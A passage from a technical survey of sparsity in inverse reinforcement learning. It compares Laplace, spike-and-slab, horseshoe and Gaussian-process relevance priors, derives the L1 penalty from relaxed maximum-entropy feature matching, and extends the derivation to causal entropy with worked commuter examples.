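For example, suppose one exit leads directly to the office and another leads to a fork between a busy road and a quiet one. Score traffic as +1 on the busy road, −1 on the quiet road and 0 on the direct one, with weight $w$. A driver who will pick her preferred road at the fork gets $|w|$ from the second exit. If a recording shows her taking that exit ten times and stops before the fork, the log-likelihood with $\eta = 1$ is

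$$-10\log\left(1 + e^{-|w|}\right),$$

which is lowest at $w = 0$. She evidently cares about traffic, but she might like it or hate it. With a Laplace prior of scale 0.5, the posterior has equal peaks at 1.39 and −1.39, each about seven times as high as the density at zero. A gradient search will find whichever peak is on its own side.

The posterior mean is exactly zero, which is a bad summary of the posterior and a fair illustration of Choi and Kim's complaint. Choosing a policy by expected return doesn't help either, because every policy has an expected return of zero. More data would help, because seeing which road she takes at the fork even once favours one peak over the other by 16 to 1.

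The Laplace prior does little to remove such peaks, because its log density is straight on either side of zero. A Gaussian's log density curves downward everywhere, so it can cancel some mild upward curvature in the log likelihood. Choi and Kim acknowledge that their method may find only a local peak, but report that these peaks still did better than the posterior mean in practice. Maximum-entropy IRL with complete trajectories avoids the problem.

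### The Laplace prior as a model of sparsity

Researchers have studied the full posterior under a Laplace prior much more closely in regression than in IRL. Park and Casella (2008), in *The Bayesian Lasso*, sampled it for a diabetes dataset with 442 observations and ten predictors. None of the posterior medians was exactly zero, but they were very close to the lasso estimates, and every lasso estimate was well inside the 95% posterior interval for its coefficient. These intervals are useful because the usual approximate standard errors for the lasso are not sensible for coefficients that it sets to zero.

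Park and Casella also found that the posterior can have two peaks if the noise level is unknown and the prior's scale doesn't depend on it. In their example, one peak is at a coefficient near 5 with little noise, and the other is at a coefficient of zero with a lot of noise. They avoid the second peak by making the prior's scale proportional to the noise level.

The corresponding unknown in IRL is the rationality coefficient $\eta$, which causes a worse problem. With a flat prior on $\eta$, a joint search for the best $\eta$ and $w$ can always shrink the penalty towards zero without changing the fit, by making $\eta$ larger and $w$ smaller. Putting the Laplace prior on the product $\eta w$ avoids this, in the same way as Park and Casella's fix.

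*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2015) raises a more serious objection. It shows that when there are many coefficients, the posterior under a Laplace prior can be far from the truth even though its peak is close. The theorem concerns $n$ coefficients, each observed once with noise of variance 1. The lasso is known to do well in this setting with a penalty of about $1/b = \sqrt{2\log n}$. But if all the true coefficients are zero, the posterior probability of being within a distance of order $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ of the truth goes to zero as $n$ grows. A good estimator gets much closer, to within about $\sqrt{s \log n}$ if $s$ coefficients are nonzero.

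With 10,000 coefficients, that penalty is about 4.3. The lasso sets any observation smaller than 4.3 to zero, so if all the true coefficients are zero, it most likely returns 10,000 zeros. But in a typical posterior sample, each coefficient is about 0.2 away from zero, and together these small errors put the sample at a distance of roughly 30 from the truth.

$b$ must be small to push the irrelevant coefficients to zero, but large enough to allow for the relevant ones. A single value can work for the peak because of its corner, but the rest of the posterior has no corner. Castillo and colleagues call the full posterior "useless for uncertainty quantification" in this setting.

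This doesn't contradict Park and Casella, who had 44 observations per coefficient. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to IRL likelihoods. Its result comes from having many weights and little data about each, a condition that fits a separate reward for each of 300,000 road segments much better than it fits 22 road features.

### Spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors

A spike-and-slab prior gives each of these jobs its own parameter:

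$$p(w_j) = (1-\rho)\,\delta_0(w_j) + \rho\, p_{\text{slab}}(w_j).$$

Here $\delta_0$ puts all its probability on exactly zero (the spike), $p_{\text{slab}}$ is a broad density for nonzero weights, and $\rho$ is the prior probability that a weight is nonzero. The analyst sets the amount of sparsity through $\rho$ and the likely size of the nonzero weights through the slab. The posterior then gives each feature an inclusion probability, the probability that its weight isn't zero.

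In the single-weight example, with $\rho = 0.5$ and the same Laplace density as the slab, a likelihood peak of 0.3 gives an inclusion probability of 42%, so the posterior puts 58% probability on a weight of exactly zero. A peak of 2 gives an inclusion probability of 99%. An analyst can report either inclusion probability directly, and the 42% is far more informative than a MAP estimate of zero.

Hirsh, Barajas-Solano and Kutz (2021), in *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery*, compare the priors on simulated data with 400 observations and ten coefficients, seven of them zero. Under the Laplace prior, many of the posteriors peaked away from zero, which they argue makes relevant and irrelevant variables hard to tell apart. They probably overstate the difficulty in this case. The nonzero coefficients are 0.2 or 0.3 in size, and each coefficient's standard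 error is only about 0.025, so the nonzero ones stand out under any of the priors. The priors differ on the seven zero coefficients, where the spike-and-slab posterior had a sharp spike at zero and its samples were truly sparse.

Castillo and colleagues prove that, unlike the Laplace prior, priors of this kind can make the whole posterior concentrate around the true coefficients at a rate comparable to the lasso's. This requires that the prior make large numbers of nonzero coefficients unlikely enough and that the predictors not be too correlated. If the nonzero coefficients are also large enough to detect, the posterior correctly identifies which ones they are.

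Exploring the full posterior takes more computation than finding its peak. With 22 features, there are about 4.2 million possible sets of nonzero weights. A sampler doesn't have to visit them all, but Castillo and colleagues put the practical limit in regression at hundreds or thousands of coefficients, far fewer than the lasso can handle. In Bayesian IRL, each step of the sampler may also require solving a decision problem.

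The horseshoe prior is a continuous alternative. It gives each weight a Gaussian prior with its own random scale:

$$w_j \sim N(0,\ \sigma_j^2 c^2), \qquad \sigma_j \sim \text{half-Cauchy}(0,1).$$

The common scale $c$ pulls all the weights towards zero, and the heavy tail of the half-Cauchy distribution lets some of them stay large. The Laplace prior has the same structure, which Park and Casella use in their sampler, but it gives each weight's variance an exponential distribution, so very small and very large variances are much rarer.

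The effect is easiest to see in the fraction by which the prior shrinks an estimate when the variance is known. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017), a survey, explains that the horseshoe is named for the shape of this fraction's distribution, which peaks at 0 and 1. With curvature 4 and $c = 0.5$, the horseshoe prior has a 20% chance of shrinking an estimate by less than a tenth and the same chance of shrinking it by more than nine tenths. For the Laplace prior with $b = 0.5$, the chances are 1% and 5%. The Laplace prior partly shrinks most weights, including the large ones, and Armagan, Dunson and Lee (2011) criticise the Bayesian lasso for this over-shrinking.

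The horseshoe prior doesn't produce exact zeros in posterior samples or means either. MAP estimation isn't useful with this prior because the prior density is infinite at zero, so every weight would be estimated as zero regardless of the data.

In IRL, the horseshoe's heavy tails can also leave a weight without a posterior mean. If the commuter never takes the toll tunnel, the likelihood never rules out extremely negative weights on tolls, and the prior's tails fall off too slowly for the mean to exist. The regularized horseshoe, which Hirsh and colleagues use, avoids this problem by limiting how large the weights that escape shrinkage can get.

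### What Bayesian IRL uses instead

IRL has hardly used spike-and-slab or horseshoe priors, and as of 2026 no published IRL method seems to put either one directly on the feature weights. Researchers are interested in full posteriors, though. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recovering a posterior distribution over rewards as the goal of Bayesian IRL. Neighbouring fields do use spike-and-slab priors. For instance, *Uncertainty-Aware Sparse Identification of Dynamical Systems via Bayesian Model Averaging* (2026) uses one to compute the probability that each candidate term belongs in an equation.

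The closest work in IRL to a spike-and-slab prior is Choi and Kim's 2013 paper. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds a reward out of logical combinations of simple yes/no features, such as "within 3 cells of a red object and not within 2 cells of a blue one". Each simple feature has an on/off variable that determines whether any combination may use it, and the prior can favour leaving most of them off. A second prior, the Indian buffet process, leaves the number of combinations open. The on/off variables work like the spike in a spike-and-slab prior, but they apply to the simple features that make up the combinations, not to the weights.

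On a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects, the method found four combinations, whereas an earlier feature-construction method needed 21. Two of the four matched the two conditions in the true reward, and the other two involved an irrelevant colour. Choi and Kim averaged the reward over the posterior to predict behaviour, but they had to pick the most probable sample to display the features, because samples with different numbers of features have no meaningful average.

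Other recent work gets small weights or small feature sets by different means. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) infers several experts' rewards at once with a Gaussian prior on the weights, and reports near-zero weights on the 14 of 16 features that didn't matter. The overall accuracy is less encouraging. After normalisation, the average distance between the true and recovered weights is 1.355, and two vectors of length 1 that far apart are almost perpendicular.

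Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use no sparse prior. They start from a large set of polynomial features and select among them by how well they correlate with trajectory probabilities. Shehab and colleagues use the term "sparsity prior" for an assumption built into an optimisation problem, not for a distribution that yields a posterior.

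### Relevance weights in Gaussian-process IRL

A related device drops the linear reward altogether. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, put a prior on the reward as a function of the features. In a Gaussian process, the rewards of any set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel gives the covariance between each pair. Leaving out a small correction for numerical stability, theirs is

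$$k(s,s') = v\exp\left(-\tfrac12\sum_j \Lambda_j\,\big(f_j(s)-f_j(s')\big)^2\right),$$

where $v$ is the overall variance and $\Lambda_j \geq 0$ is the relevance of feature $j$. If $\Lambda_j$ is zero, two states that differ only in feature $j$ must have the same reward. If it is large, even a small difference in that feature allows very different rewards.

Zero relevance is a stronger condition than a zero weight in a linear reward, because it rules out any influence from the feature, including through combinations with other features. It can also be a more natural kind of sparsity. The driver who wanted the one car park that was neither covered nor central needed four nonzero weights in a linear reward, but a Gaussian process can represent her preference with only two relevant features, however many others the analyst includes.

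Levine and colleagues tried several penalties to encourage sparse relevances and got the best results from $\sum_j \log(1+\Lambda_j)$. This penalty has a slope of 1 at zero, so it can hold a relevance at exactly zero, as an L1 penalty can. Its slope drops to 0.1 by $\Lambda_j = 9$, so it barely shrinks the relevances of features that clearly matter, somewhat like the horseshoe prior.

They maximise over the relevances instead of averaging over them, so these zeros are again a property of the peak, and the objective generally has several peaks. With a more flexible kernel, they needed random restarts to find a good peak. *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes* (2021) puts a spike-and-slab prior on similar relevance parameters, which gives each feature an inclusion probability, but it does this for ordinary prediction problems, not IRL.

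In their experiments, Levine and colleagues' method did better than maximum-entropy IRL with a Laplace prior, particularly when they transferred the learned reward to new environments. They chose tasks with nonlinear rewards, which are hard for a linear method, and they expect the two approaches to perform comparably when good linear features are available. The methods differ in both the form of the reward and the treatment of relevance, so the comparison doesn't show how much the relevance weights contributed.

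## Relaxed feature matching and the L1 penalty as two forms of one problem

The L1 penalty can also be derived without a prior, by asking how closely a maximum-entropy model should match the observed feature averages. The argument doesn't need sequences of decisions, so it is easier to follow for density estimation, where the task is to estimate a probability distribution from a sample.

The four car parks from the earlier example are each either covered or not and either central or not. A driver parks 20 times, 14 times in a covered car park and 11 times in a central one. The binary features "covered" and "central" therefore have observed averages of 0.70 and 0.55. The baseline distribution $q_0$ gives each car park a probability of 1/4.

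The maximum-entropy principle recommends the distribution that reproduces the observed averages and otherwise stays as close to the baseline as possible:

$$\min_p\ D(p\,\|\,q_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[f_j] = \tilde f_j \ \text{ for every } j,$$

where $D(p\,\|\,q_0) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q_0(x)}$ is the relative entropy, which is zero if $p = q_0$ and positive otherwise. With a uniform baseline, minimising it is the same as maximising entropy. The solution has the same exponential form as the trajectory model,

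$$p_w(x) = \frac{q_0(x)\exp(w\cdot f(x))}{Z(w)},$$

and its weights are the maximum-likelihood weights.

In this example the two features are independent under $p_w$, and each predicted average is $e^{w_j}/(1+e^{w_j})$. Exact matching gives weights of $\log(0.70/0.30) = 0.847$ for covered and $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.201$ for central.

### Why exact matching overfits

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) point out in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* that observed averages almost never equal the true ones. The true distribution therefore usually violates the constraints that exact matching imposes. For example, a driver who doesn't care whether a car park is central, and picks a central one half the time, has only an 18% chance of picking a central one on exactly 10 of 20 occasions. The other 82% of the time, exact matching gives "central" a nonzero weight.

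The problem gets worse with more features. Dudík and colleagues modeled where bird species live from a limited number of sightings. Some of their models used threshold features, which equal one when a variable such as temperature exceeds a cutoff and zero otherwise, with up to 58,064 cutoffs per variable. Matching all of these features exactly would confine a species to the precise values at which someone had seen it. With very little slack, the fitted curves for the Yellow-throated Vireo had many peaks that captured single sightings, and these peaks disappeared when the slack was a hundred times larger.

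When a feature never occurs in the sample, like the commuter's toll tunnel, matching its average of zero requires a weight of minus infinity.

The remedy is to let each predicted average miss the observed one by up to a slack $\varepsilon_j$:

$$\min_p\ D(p\,\|\,q_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|\tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_p[f_j]\big| \le \varepsilon_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

Kazama and Tsujii introduced these box constraints as a working method for language processing in *Evaluation and Extension of Maximum Entropy Models with Inequality Constraints* (2003). Khudanpur had suggested similar bounds in 1995, but nobody had tried them on language processing tasks, according to Kazama and Tsujii's *Maximum Entropy Models with Inequality Constraints* (2005).

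### From slack to penalty

The derivation below follows Dudík and colleagues, with the steps arranged as in *Efficient first-order algorithms for large-scale, non-smooth maximum entropy models* (Langlois, Buch and Darbon, 2024).

Start by turning each constraint into a term of the objective. Let $u_j = \tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_p[f_j]$ be the gap between the observed and predicted averages. Then

$$\sup_{w_j}\,\big(w_j u_j - \varepsilon_j |w_j|\big) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |u_j| \le \varepsilon_j,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

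If the gap is within the slack, no choice of $w_j$ makes the expression positive, so the best choice is $w_j = 0$. If the gap is larger than the slack, a weight with the same sign as the gap makes the expression positive, and increasing the weight makes it as large as one likes. Adding these terms to the relative entropy therefore enforces the constraints:

$$\min_p\ \sup_w\ \Big[ D(p\,\|\,q_0) + \sum_j w_j\big(\tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_p[f_j]\big) - \sum_j \varepsilon_j|w_j| \Big].$$

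The bracket is convex in $p$ and concave in $w$, and Fenchel's duality theorem allows the minimum and the supremum to trade places. So fix $w$ and minimise over $p$ first. Only two terms involve $p$, and the definition of $p_w$ gives

$$D(p\,\|\,q_0) - w\cdot\mathbb{E}_p[f] = D(p\,\|\,p_w) - \log Z(w).$$

The relative entropy on the right is smallest, at zero, when $p = p_w$. This is where the exponential form comes from. What remains is a problem in the weights alone:

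$$\sup_w\ \Big[ w\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(w) - \sum_j \varepsilon_j|w_j| \Big].$$

The log loss of the sample is $L(w) = L(0) - w\cdot\tilde f + \log Z(w)$, where $L(0)$ is the loss of the baseline. The bracket is therefore $L(0) - L(w) - \sum_j \varepsilon_j|w_j|$, and maximising it means solving

$$\min_w\ \Big[ L(w) + \sum_j \varepsilon_j |w_j| \Big].$$

So the slack allowed on a feature's average is also the strength of the L1 penalty on its weight. With no slack, the penalty vanishes and the problem becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation* (2004) had already used this equivalence to prove bounds on the estimation error.

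Comparing the penalty with the one from a Laplace prior gives $\varepsilon_j = 1/(m b_j)$. Dudík, Blei and Schapire (2007), in *Hierarchical Maximum Entropy Density Estimation*, describe relaxed matching, L1-penalised likelihood and MAP estimation with a Laplace prior as formally equivalent, but find relaxed matching easier to reason about when setting the penalty. A slack has the same units as the feature, and most people can judge how far off an average might be more easily than they can judge the scale of a prior on weights. The equivalence covers only the MAP estimate, because the box constraints do not define a posterior.

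A positive slack on every feature also keeps every weight finite. The log loss of a discrete outcome can't go below zero, while the penalty grows without limit, so at some point making a weight more extreme adds more to the penalty than it can take off the loss. The toll tunnel would get a negative but finite weight.

The fitted distribution is always unique, but the weights may not be. If the analyst records the feature "covered" twice under different names and gives both copies the same slack, every split of a weight of 0.4 into two nonnegative parts gives the same predictions and the same total penalty. A solver could return 0.4 and 0, which has a single nonzero weight, or 0.2 and 0.2.

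### Which weights are zero

At the minimum, the slope of the log loss has to balance the slope of the penalty. Since $\partial L/\partial w_j = \mathbb{E}_w[f_j] - \tilde f_j$, the fitted model satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}
w_j > 0 &\ \Rightarrow\ \tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_w[f_j] = \varepsilon_j,\\
w_j < 0 &\ \Rightarrow\ \tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_w[f_j] = -\varepsilon_j,\\
w_j = 0 &\ \Rightarrow\ \big|\tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_w[f_j]\big| \le \varepsilon_j.
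\end{aligned}$$

A feature's weight is zero if the gap between the model's expected value for that feature and the average in the demonstrations is smaller than the slack. If the weight is nonzero, the gap equals the slack, and the model's expected value lies on the side of the demonstrated average nearer to what the model would predict without that weight.

These conditions explain the commuter's MAP estimate. She faces a single fork, so her problem is density estimation with two outcomes. With ten mornings and $b = 0.5$, the slack is 0.2 for every feature. The fitted model's expected minutes differ from her average by exactly 0.2, while its expected turns differ by only 0.13, so only minutes has a nonzero weight.

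They also show what went wrong when the analyst switched to hours. A slack of 0.2 hours is 12 minutes, but the two routes differ by only 6 minutes. No prediction could miss by enough to violate the constraint, so time received a weight of zero.

Whether a feature gets a nonzero weight depends on its gap under the fitted model, not under the baseline. The baseline's prediction for turns is off by 0.8, well outside the slack, so turns would get a nonzero weight if it were the only feature. Once minutes is in the model, turns no longer needs one. Similarly, when Kazama and Tsujii added word pairs to a text classifier, an average of 222 single-word features went from nonzero weights to zero. They warn that the reverse can also happen, since giving one feature a weight can push another feature's prediction out of its slack.

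A zero weight also means only that the baseline and the other features predict a feature's average well enough. The feature may still be relevant to the outcome. If most of the available spaces were covered, so that the baseline put 65% of the driver's choices in covered car parks, her actual 70% would be within a slack of 0.10, so the weight for "covered" would be zero.

The upper and lower limits can differ, and an analyst can drop one of them. If the only requirement is that the predicted average must not exceed the observed one by more than the slack, the weight cannot be positive. This restriction would make sense for tolls if the analyst is sure that no driver prefers to pay them. Kazama and Tsujii tested the opposite restriction, to nonnegative weights, on text classification. It did slightly worse than the two-sided version on both of their datasets, so some of the negative weights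 were probably useful.

### The two-feature example

With a slack of 0.10 on both features, the predicted average can range from 0.60 to 0.80 for "covered" and from 0.45 to 0.65 for "central". The baseline predicts 0.50 for both. The permitted distribution closest to the baseline therefore has averages of 0.60 for "covered" and 0.50 for "central".

| | Covered | Central |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 0.70 | 0.55 |
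| Baseline prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight, exact matching | 0.847 | 0.201 |
| Prediction, slack 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Weight, slack 0.10 | 0.405 | 0 |

The weight for "covered" is $\log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405$. The two problems also have the same optimal value, as they should. The relative entropy of the fitted distribution is 0.0201, and the penalised loss is lower than the baseline's loss by the same amount.

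In this example, relaxed matching is soft thresholding applied to averages. It shrinks the difference between the observed average and the baseline by 0.10, stopping at zero. The difference falls from 0.20 to 0.10 for "covered" and to zero for "central". This makes the fit to the sample a little worse, with an average log loss of 1.326, compared with 1.299 under exact matching and 1.386 for the baseline.

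Dudík and colleagues give an algorithm that solves this example in one step. It starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly changes the single weight expected to give the largest improvement, using a formula for the size of the change. Here it sets the weight for "covered" to 0.405, after which no further change gives an improvement. With thousands of features, the weights of many irrelevant ones may never need updating.

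The zero weight on "central" is also stable. Dudík and colleagues call a zero "true" if it survives small changes to the observed averages and the slack. Here the weight stays at zero if the driver picks a central car park on anywhere from 8 to 12 of the 20 occasions. A driver who is indifferent to being central would therefore get a zero weight 74% of the time, compared with only 18% under exact matching.

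### Other ways of relaxing the constraints

Not every relaxation produces zeros. One alternative is to drop the hard limit and charge for the squared gap, by adding $\sum_j u_j^2/(2\alpha)$ to the relative entropy. The same derivation then gives a squared penalty on the weights, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The optimality condition becomes

$$\tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_w[f_j] = \alpha w_j.$$

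With the squared penalty, a weight is zero only if the prediction matches the observed average exactly, which would be a coincidence. One advantage of this penalty is that it makes the problem strongly concave in the weights, as *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, so there is only one solution even with duplicate features.

Limiting the length of the vector of gaps, $\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}$, gives a penalty on the unsquared length of the weight vector. *Dual Training of Energy-Based Models with Overparametrized Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) also describes this pairing. The unsquared penalty has a corner only where every weight is zero, so it can set all the weights to zero together but doesn't select individual features. Dudík and colleagues prove that the squared and unsquared penalties produce the same set of models as their strengths vary, so an analyst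 who tunes the strength can use the squared one, which is usually easier to compute.

Smoothing the L1 penalty also removes the exact zeros from the weights. Dudík and colleagues analyse the penalty $c\,\varepsilon_j \log\cosh(w_j/c)$, which is close to $\varepsilon_j|w_j|$ when $|w_j|$ is much larger than $c$. Its slope at zero is zero, so even a slight feature mismatch moves the weight away from zero. Making $c$ smaller brings the weights closer to the L1 solution but tends to slow the solver.

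Combining the L1 and squared penalties, as in the elastic net, still allows weights of exactly zero. A gap of up to $\varepsilon_j$ then incurs no penalty, and a larger gap incurs a penalty that depends on the square of the excess.

In the car park example, with $\varepsilon = 0.10$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $c = 0.1$, the penalties give these weights:

| Penalty on each weight | Covered | Central |
|---|---|---|
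| None (exact matching) | 0.847 | 0.201 |
| L1 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.403 | 0.100 |
| Smoothed L1 | 0.406 | 0.042 |
| L1 plus squared | 0.200 | 0 |

The first three penalties have almost the same effect on "covered" here, and differ only in their effect on "central", for which the evidence is weak. An analyst could round the 0.042 down to zero, but would have to choose a cutoff, which is unnecessary with the L1 penalty.

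### How weights enter as the slack shrinks

If the slack is large enough, the baseline satisfies every constraint and all the weights are zero. With a common slack for all features, the first weight becomes nonzero when the slack drops below

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \max_j \big|\tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_{q_0}[f_j]\big|,$$

the largest gap between an observed average and the baseline's prediction. For the driver this is 0.20, the gap for "covered". "Central" joins at 0.05.

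| Slack | Predicted covered | Predicted central | Weight, covered | Weight, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.201 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.619 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.754 | 0.120 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.847 | 0.201 |

The order in which the features enter here depends only on their gaps from the baseline, because neither feature affects the other's prediction. When features are correlated, the gaps alone don't determine the order.

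The predictions in the table move in straight lines between these events, but the weights follow curves. In lasso regression the weights also move in straight lines, so the whole path is easy to compute at once. *Piecewise linear regularized solution paths* (2007) explains that straight weight paths generally require a loss made of quadratic or linear pieces, and the log loss isn't made of such pieces. Solvers for maximum-entropy models therefore usually compute the solution at a series of slack values, starting each time from the previous solution.

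There is an exception when every outcome has its own indicator feature. *The Maximum Entropy Relaxation Path* (Dubiner, Gavish and Singer, 2013) studies this case with the same slack for every outcome. An outcome whose fitted probability is strictly within the slack keeps its baseline probability, multiplied by a factor common to all such outcomes. Every other outcome has a fitted probability exactly one slack away from its observed frequency. The fitted probabilities change linearly with the slack until an outcome switches groups. With $n$ outcomes, there are at most $n^2$ of these linear segments, and Dubiner and colleagues can compute them all exactly.

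Minutes and turns can explain the commuter's choices equally well. The gap in predicted turns is always two thirds of the gap in predicted minutes, so the constraint on minutes reaches its limit first, and the weight on turns stays at zero as long as the slack is positive. As the slack goes to zero, the estimate approaches −0.141 per minute. At exactly zero, every combination on the line of equally good rewards becomes a solution again. Even a weak penalty can therefore choose a sparse reward among ones that fit equally well, although here the choice still depends on the units.

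Langlois and colleagues traced paths on a much larger problem, estimating where wildfires start in the western United States from 35 features. They used elastic-net penalties with different mixes of L1 and squared terms. With every mix, fire-weather features such as temperature and rainfall entered first, followed by topography, vegetation, human activity and conditions in earlier periods. The mix did affect how many features entered. At the end of the most L1-heavy path, six fire-weather features had nonzero weights, compared with fourteen at the end of the least L1-heavy path, though both ended at a slack of 5% of the largest initial gap. Many of those features are different summaries of temperature and dryness, so they probably overlap a lot, and a heavy squared penalty tends to share weight among overlapping features. The features selected by the end of these paths agreed well with earlier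 studies of what drives fires. But the baseline was a model trained on the same features, so the paths show which features improve on that model, not which ones matter most overall.

Kazama and Tsujii's experiments show how sparse the solution can be when features greatly outnumber examples. They trained classifiers to assign subject terms to medical abstracts, with an average of 116,452 possible features per classifier and about 10,000 training abstracts. Relaxed matching kept 1,258 features and scored 61.2 on a standard 0-to-100 accuracy measure. A squared penalty scored 59.2 and exact matching 58.4.

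The results on Reuters news articles are harder to interpret. Relaxed matching scored 87.4, compared with 87.0 for the squared penalty and 86.4 for exact matching, and it dropped 85% of the features. But the best slack was about $2.5 \times 10^{-15}$, which hardly relaxes anything. With 63,150 features and 7,048 articles, many sets of weights could fit almost equally well, and a tiny penalty may have been enough to pick a sparse one, as it was for the commuter. Some of the zeros could also be weights that the solver had barely moved from their starting point when it stopped.

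## L1-regularized maximum entropy for sequential behaviour

Most IRL demonstrations are sequences of choices, unlike a driver's single choice of car park. If the dynamics are deterministic and every trajectory starts in the same state, the density result applies directly. Each feasible trajectory is one outcome, its features are the totals $f(\tau)$, and relaxed matching again gives the log loss plus $\sum_j \varepsilon_j|w_j|$.

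The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so a solver can't list them all. Instead it works backwards from the last step to compute action probabilities, then forwards to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Together, these two passes give the expected totals of all $n$ features, so updating all the weights at once usually makes more sense than updating them one at a time.

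The sample size is the number of trajectories, not the number of steps, because each state depends on the one before. Ten demonstrations of 100 steps therefore give a sample size of 10, not 1,000.

### Crediting the driver with luck

Suppose a driver can choose between a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, and a back road with a level crossing. The back road takes 10 minutes if the crossing is open and 40 if a train is coming. Each happens half the time, so the back road averages 25 minutes. The driver always takes the main road, and the analyst has watched her long enough that sampling error is negligible.

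The simplest way to handle random dynamics is to multiply each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its transitions:

$$P(\tau \mid w) \propto \exp(w\cdot f(\tau)) \prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

With minutes as the only feature, matching her average of 20 requires a weight of −0.023 per minute. The model then assigns 51% probability to the main road, 32% to the back road with the crossing open and 16% to the back road with a train coming. The average is 20 minutes only because the crossing is open on two-thirds of the model's back-road trips. A real driver who took the back road 49% of the time would average 22.4 minutes.

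Gleave and Toyer explain that such a model lets the agent obtain a favourable outcome at a "log cost". In their example, a safe path leads to a reward of 1, and a shortcut leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 or −100. Without discounting, the model gives the lucky shortcut a probability of one third and the unlucky one practically zero.

### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced causal entropy to solve this problem. They hold the transition probabilities fixed and measure the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knows at the time:

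$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}).$$

The policy that maximises this quantity while matching the feature expectations chooses each action with probability $\exp(Q_w(s,a) - V_w(s))$, where

$$Q_w(s,a) = w\cdot f(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_w(s')\mid s,a], \qquad V_w(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q_w(s,a).$$

The average over next states is outside the logarithm, so a bad outcome counts in proportion to its probability. In Gleave and Toyer's example, the shortcut has a value of −49.5, and its probability under the model is about $10^{-22}$.

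For the driver who always takes the main road, exact matching now requires a weight of minus infinity. Allowing half a minute of slack makes the weight finite, at −0.44 per minute, and the model then gives the back road a probability of 10%.

Ziebart and colleagues prove three theorems: the recursive form above, the gradient (observed minus predicted feature expectations), and a guarantee that the model has the smallest possible worst-case log loss among predictors given only the feature expectations and the dynamics. None of the theorems covers regularization. They remark that uncertainty from small samples "can be rigorously addressed by extending the duality analysis" of Dudík and Schapire, but don't give the extension.

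It is fairly short. As Gleave and Toyer note, the problem is not convex in general when the policy is the variable. It becomes convex if the variables are the frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action. Feature expectations are linear in these frequencies, and causal entropy is concave in them, a result that Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) cite in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The steps from the car park problem then give

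$$\min_w\ \Big[ V_w(s_0) - w\cdot\tilde f + \sum_j \varepsilon_j|w_j| \Big],$$

with $V_w(s_0)$ in place of $\log Z(w)$.

The slack also makes the worst-case guarantee more useful, because the guarantee then covers any demonstrator whose true feature expectations are within the slack of the observed averages. Exact matching would require the two to be equal, which they almost never are.

However, random dynamics break the exact equivalence between relaxed matching and the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. Without discounting, the log-likelihood of the actions in one trajectory is

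$$w\cdot f(\tau) - V_w(s_0) + \sum_t \Big(\mathbb{E}[V_w(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t] - V_w(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

The last sum adds up the differences between the value the agent could expect at each step and the value of the state it reached. It averages to zero over many demonstrations but not over a few, and relaxed matching leaves it out.

For example, suppose a second driver takes the main road on six mornings and the back road on four, and finds the crossing open on three of those four. Her average is 19 minutes, although no policy can average less than 20. Any slack below one minute therefore makes the constraint impossible to satisfy. A slack of 1.5 minutes gives a weight of −0.44 per minute and predicts that she takes the back road on only 10% of mornings. Her choices alone would give a weight of only −0.08, so most of the estimate comes from her luck in finding the crossing open.

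One remedy is to maximise the L1-penalised likelihood of her actions, which does not depend on how the trains turned out, though this objective may no longer be convex. Another is to combine her action frequencies with the known dynamics, which gives an average of $0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 25 = 22$ minutes to use in place of the observed 19. This works for one fork, but it requires estimating what the demonstrator does in every relevant state, and ten demonstrations are rarely enough for that.

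### Relative entropy IRL

An analyst often doesn't know the transition probabilities at all. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of relaxed matching for this case. They consider trajectories of a fixed length and choose a baseline policy, such as picking actions at random. The baseline distribution is then

$$q_0(\tau) = D(\tau)\,U(\tau),$$

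where $D$ is the probability of the starting state and the transitions, and $U$ is the probability of the actions under the baseline policy.

Relaxed matching with this baseline works as it does in the car park problem. The fitted distribution is $P(\tau\mid w) = q_0(\tau)\exp(w\cdot f(\tau))/Z(w)$, and the weights minimise the log loss plus $\sum_j \varepsilon_j|w_j|$.

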